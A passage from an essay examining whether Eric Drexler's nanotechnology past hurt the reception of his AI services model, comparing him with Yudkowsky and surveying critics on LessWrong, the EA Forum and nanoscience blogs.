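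Yudkowsky answered that he had mostly switched to saying "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" made people panic about the chemistry. titotal thought this was worse, since ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds.

### Whether the damage reaches Drexler

titotal was much kinder to Drexler than to Yudkowsky, describing his thesis as "an impressive first theoretical pass" and accusations of pseudoscience against him as unfair. The post discusses Drexler only as a nanotechnologist. When the discussion reached LessWrong, a commenter objected to lumping the two men together, on the ground that Yudkowsky seriously underestimates how hard nanotechnology is while Drexler has been cautious about how much research it needs. Another was sceptical, because Drexler had apparently expected ordinary scientists to succeed within his lifetime.

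Drexler's dates were too early. But Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligent AI could do decades of this research in days, a claim Drexler need not share. In the 2013 thread, a participant who had tried to make a career of molecular nanotechnology had already said that Drexler got the physics right and that Yudkowsky's claims went well beyond Drexler's.

People can doubt nanobots and still share even Yudkowsky's broader worry about AI. Lysenko, a LessWrong commenter, found a nanobot apocalypse implausible on energy grounds but was still generally worried about AI. Another post on the forum, *grey goo is unlikely*, examines the supposed advantages of nanobots over living cells. It argues, for instance, that a microscopic machine could not print with melted material as a 3D printer does, because it could not keep one part much hotter than the next. It also mentions the complaint that Smalley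 made up an unworkable approach and then argued against it. In this community, Smalley can serve as an example of how not to criticise someone, which helps Drexler.

Drexler's model of AI services doesn't depend on nanobots, so the flaws in Yudkowsky's scenario are no logical reason to reject it. The flaws could still hurt Drexler's credibility with readers who know the two men only as nanotechnology enthusiasts who moved on to AI.

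Yudkowsky's career also suggests that a history with nanotechnology does only limited damage. A LessWrong commenter reported seeing several social media posts in which AI sceptics gave his "crazy leaps of faith about nanotech" as a main reason for their doubts. His views on nanotechnology therefore lost him some readers, but he remained one of the best-known writers on AI risk, and his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, became a bestseller. This makes nanotechnology unlikely to be the whole reason fewer people know Drexler's work on AI. The comparison is far from perfect, because Yudkowsky founded the forum where much of the debate took place, his message is much more frightening, and, unlike Drexler, he never lost a public argument to a Nobel laureate.

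### The argument from past technology scares

Some people dismiss AI risk because earlier generations also panicked about new technologies, including bicycles and electricity. Someone on the EA Forum who disagreed suggested spending up to $20,000 on a list of past predictions of doom, presumably including those about nuclear weapons. The list would record whether the people building each technology shared the fear, and whether the arguments could have survived scrutiny at the time.

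A commenter replied that the closest match to AI was the fear of grey goo and molecular nanotechnology in the early 2000s. Around 2005 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which Chris Phoenix had co-founded, warned of arms races, expected the technology within ten years and wanted a single international body to control it. The commenter added that some people who had believed the hype, "like Drexler and Yudkowsky", were now in the AI risk movement and "using the exact same language".

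Another reader thought this was unfair to Drexler, whose AI report disputes much of Yudkowsky's case, and found Drexler more moderate and more interesting on AI than Yudkowsky. This reader accepted that Drexler sees some risk, and said the correction did not affect the commenter's main point.

Nanotechnology suits the sceptics' argument better than bicycles do, because many of the people who warned about it understood the technology and wanted it to succeed. But nobody managed to build it, so it caused no catastrophe. It is good evidence that experts can be badly wrong about when a technology will arrive, but almost no evidence about how dangerous a powerful technology is once it exists. The comparison was stronger when advanced AI was as hypothetical as assemblers. Now that capable AI systems are in wide use, critics need an argument about what those systems do.

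The comparison is partly right about Drexler himself. He gave up the claim that grey goo might arise by accident, and in his AI report he argues against the most alarming scenario, so he is an odd example of someone repeating a failed scare. But the commenter also mentioned arms races, and Drexler has carried that warning over from nanotechnology to AI. A reader who thinks the warning was empty talk about nanotechnology has some reason to be wary of it about AI.

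Journalists and essayists who compare nanotechnology with AI write more often about hype than about fear. Gizmodo's *Remember When Nanotech Was the Next Big Thing* treats "nano" as a marketing word that came after "dot-com" and before "AI". The science writer Philip Ball, in *Techno-pipe dreams*, recalls Bill Joy's alarm in 2000 and urges readers not to let Silicon Valley's "magical thinking" trick them again. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* puts Drexler near the centre of that story, as the person who added self-replicating assemblers to Feynman's vision. Readers who learned about Drexler from such articles might well distrust anything he wrote about AI, though the articles give no reason to think his model of AI services is wrong.

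### How audiences differ

Readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum generally knew much about Drexler's past, and few of them held it against his AI work in writing. They belonged to a small community. In 2018 Garfinkel estimated that probably fewer than a hundred people were working on the safety or governance of AI with its very long-term effects in mind. A few well-known people could easily shape the debate in a group that small.

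Drexler thinks something like this happened. In a comment on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, he blamed "unitary-agent social proof", meaning that people expected a single powerful agent partly because everyone around them did. He thought the process began with claims that his alternative was impossible and then reinforced itself. He believed the worst was over, since interest in systems made of many parts was growing. He has an obvious interest in thinking that his opponents were following the crowd, but his comment explained the neglect without blaming the nanotechnology disputes, which would also have been an easy excuse.

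There is much less evidence about machine learning researchers. Garfinkel said that many of them, perhaps most, found summaries of the usual worries about AI catastrophe implausible, and that sceptics rarely took the time to write down their reasons. He thought researchers would more easily recognise the problems described in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others about making AI systems behave as intended. Chemists had never denounced Bostrom, but engineers ignored him too, so they could ignore Drexler for the same reasons.

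Citation counts would be a poor way to settle this. Shah, Ngo, Hanson and most of the others who discussed Drexler's report at length did so in blog and forum posts, which academic indexes largely miss. A low count could also reflect dislike of Drexler, lack of interest in the subject, or reluctance to read a 210-page report that contains no experiments.

Policy organisations and funders had more opportunity to treat Drexler's work on AI separately from his work on nanotechnology. Moriarty's comments to Open Philanthropy (2014) on the feasibility of atomically precise manufacturing would not help an organisation decide whether to take Drexler's advice on AI. Several organisations have taken him on as a researcher or adviser. Any that rejected him because of nanotechnology would have had little reason to announce it.

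Nanoscientists knew Drexler's earlier work best, but their criticism rarely concerns AI. In *The slow road to digital matter*, published on Soft Machines, Richard Jones explains that heat jostles objects at the nanoscale, surfaces stick strongly, and water is so viscous that inertia hardly matters. He applies this to Kurzweil's idea of tiny robots travelling through the body. It is a serious objection to machines in the bloodstream, including the ones Yudkowsky describes, but it has no bearing on whether companies will build AI as services or agents.

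Much of what AI readers hear from nanoscientists also comes from Jones and Moriarty. Open Philanthropy consulted both, participants in the 2013 thread discussed Jones, and titotal relied on Moriarty. Both are sceptical of Drexler's machines but more generous to him than Smalley was, and Moriarty spent laboratory time on the idea. Readers who learned about the subject from them would have come away thinking that Drexler was probably wrong about his machines, but not that he was a crank.

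Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who trained as a physicist, independently reached a similar judgment. In his online notes on nanotechnology, he recalls reading *Engines of Creation* around 1990 and being convinced, but by March 2004 he no longer was. He recommends the exchange with Smalley for part of the case against Drexler, and thinks molecular technology has turned out to be wetter and messier than Drexler expected. In July 2026 he still called the book a model of "intellectually serious speculation" and strongly recommended it. He doesn't mention Drexler's work on AI in the notes.
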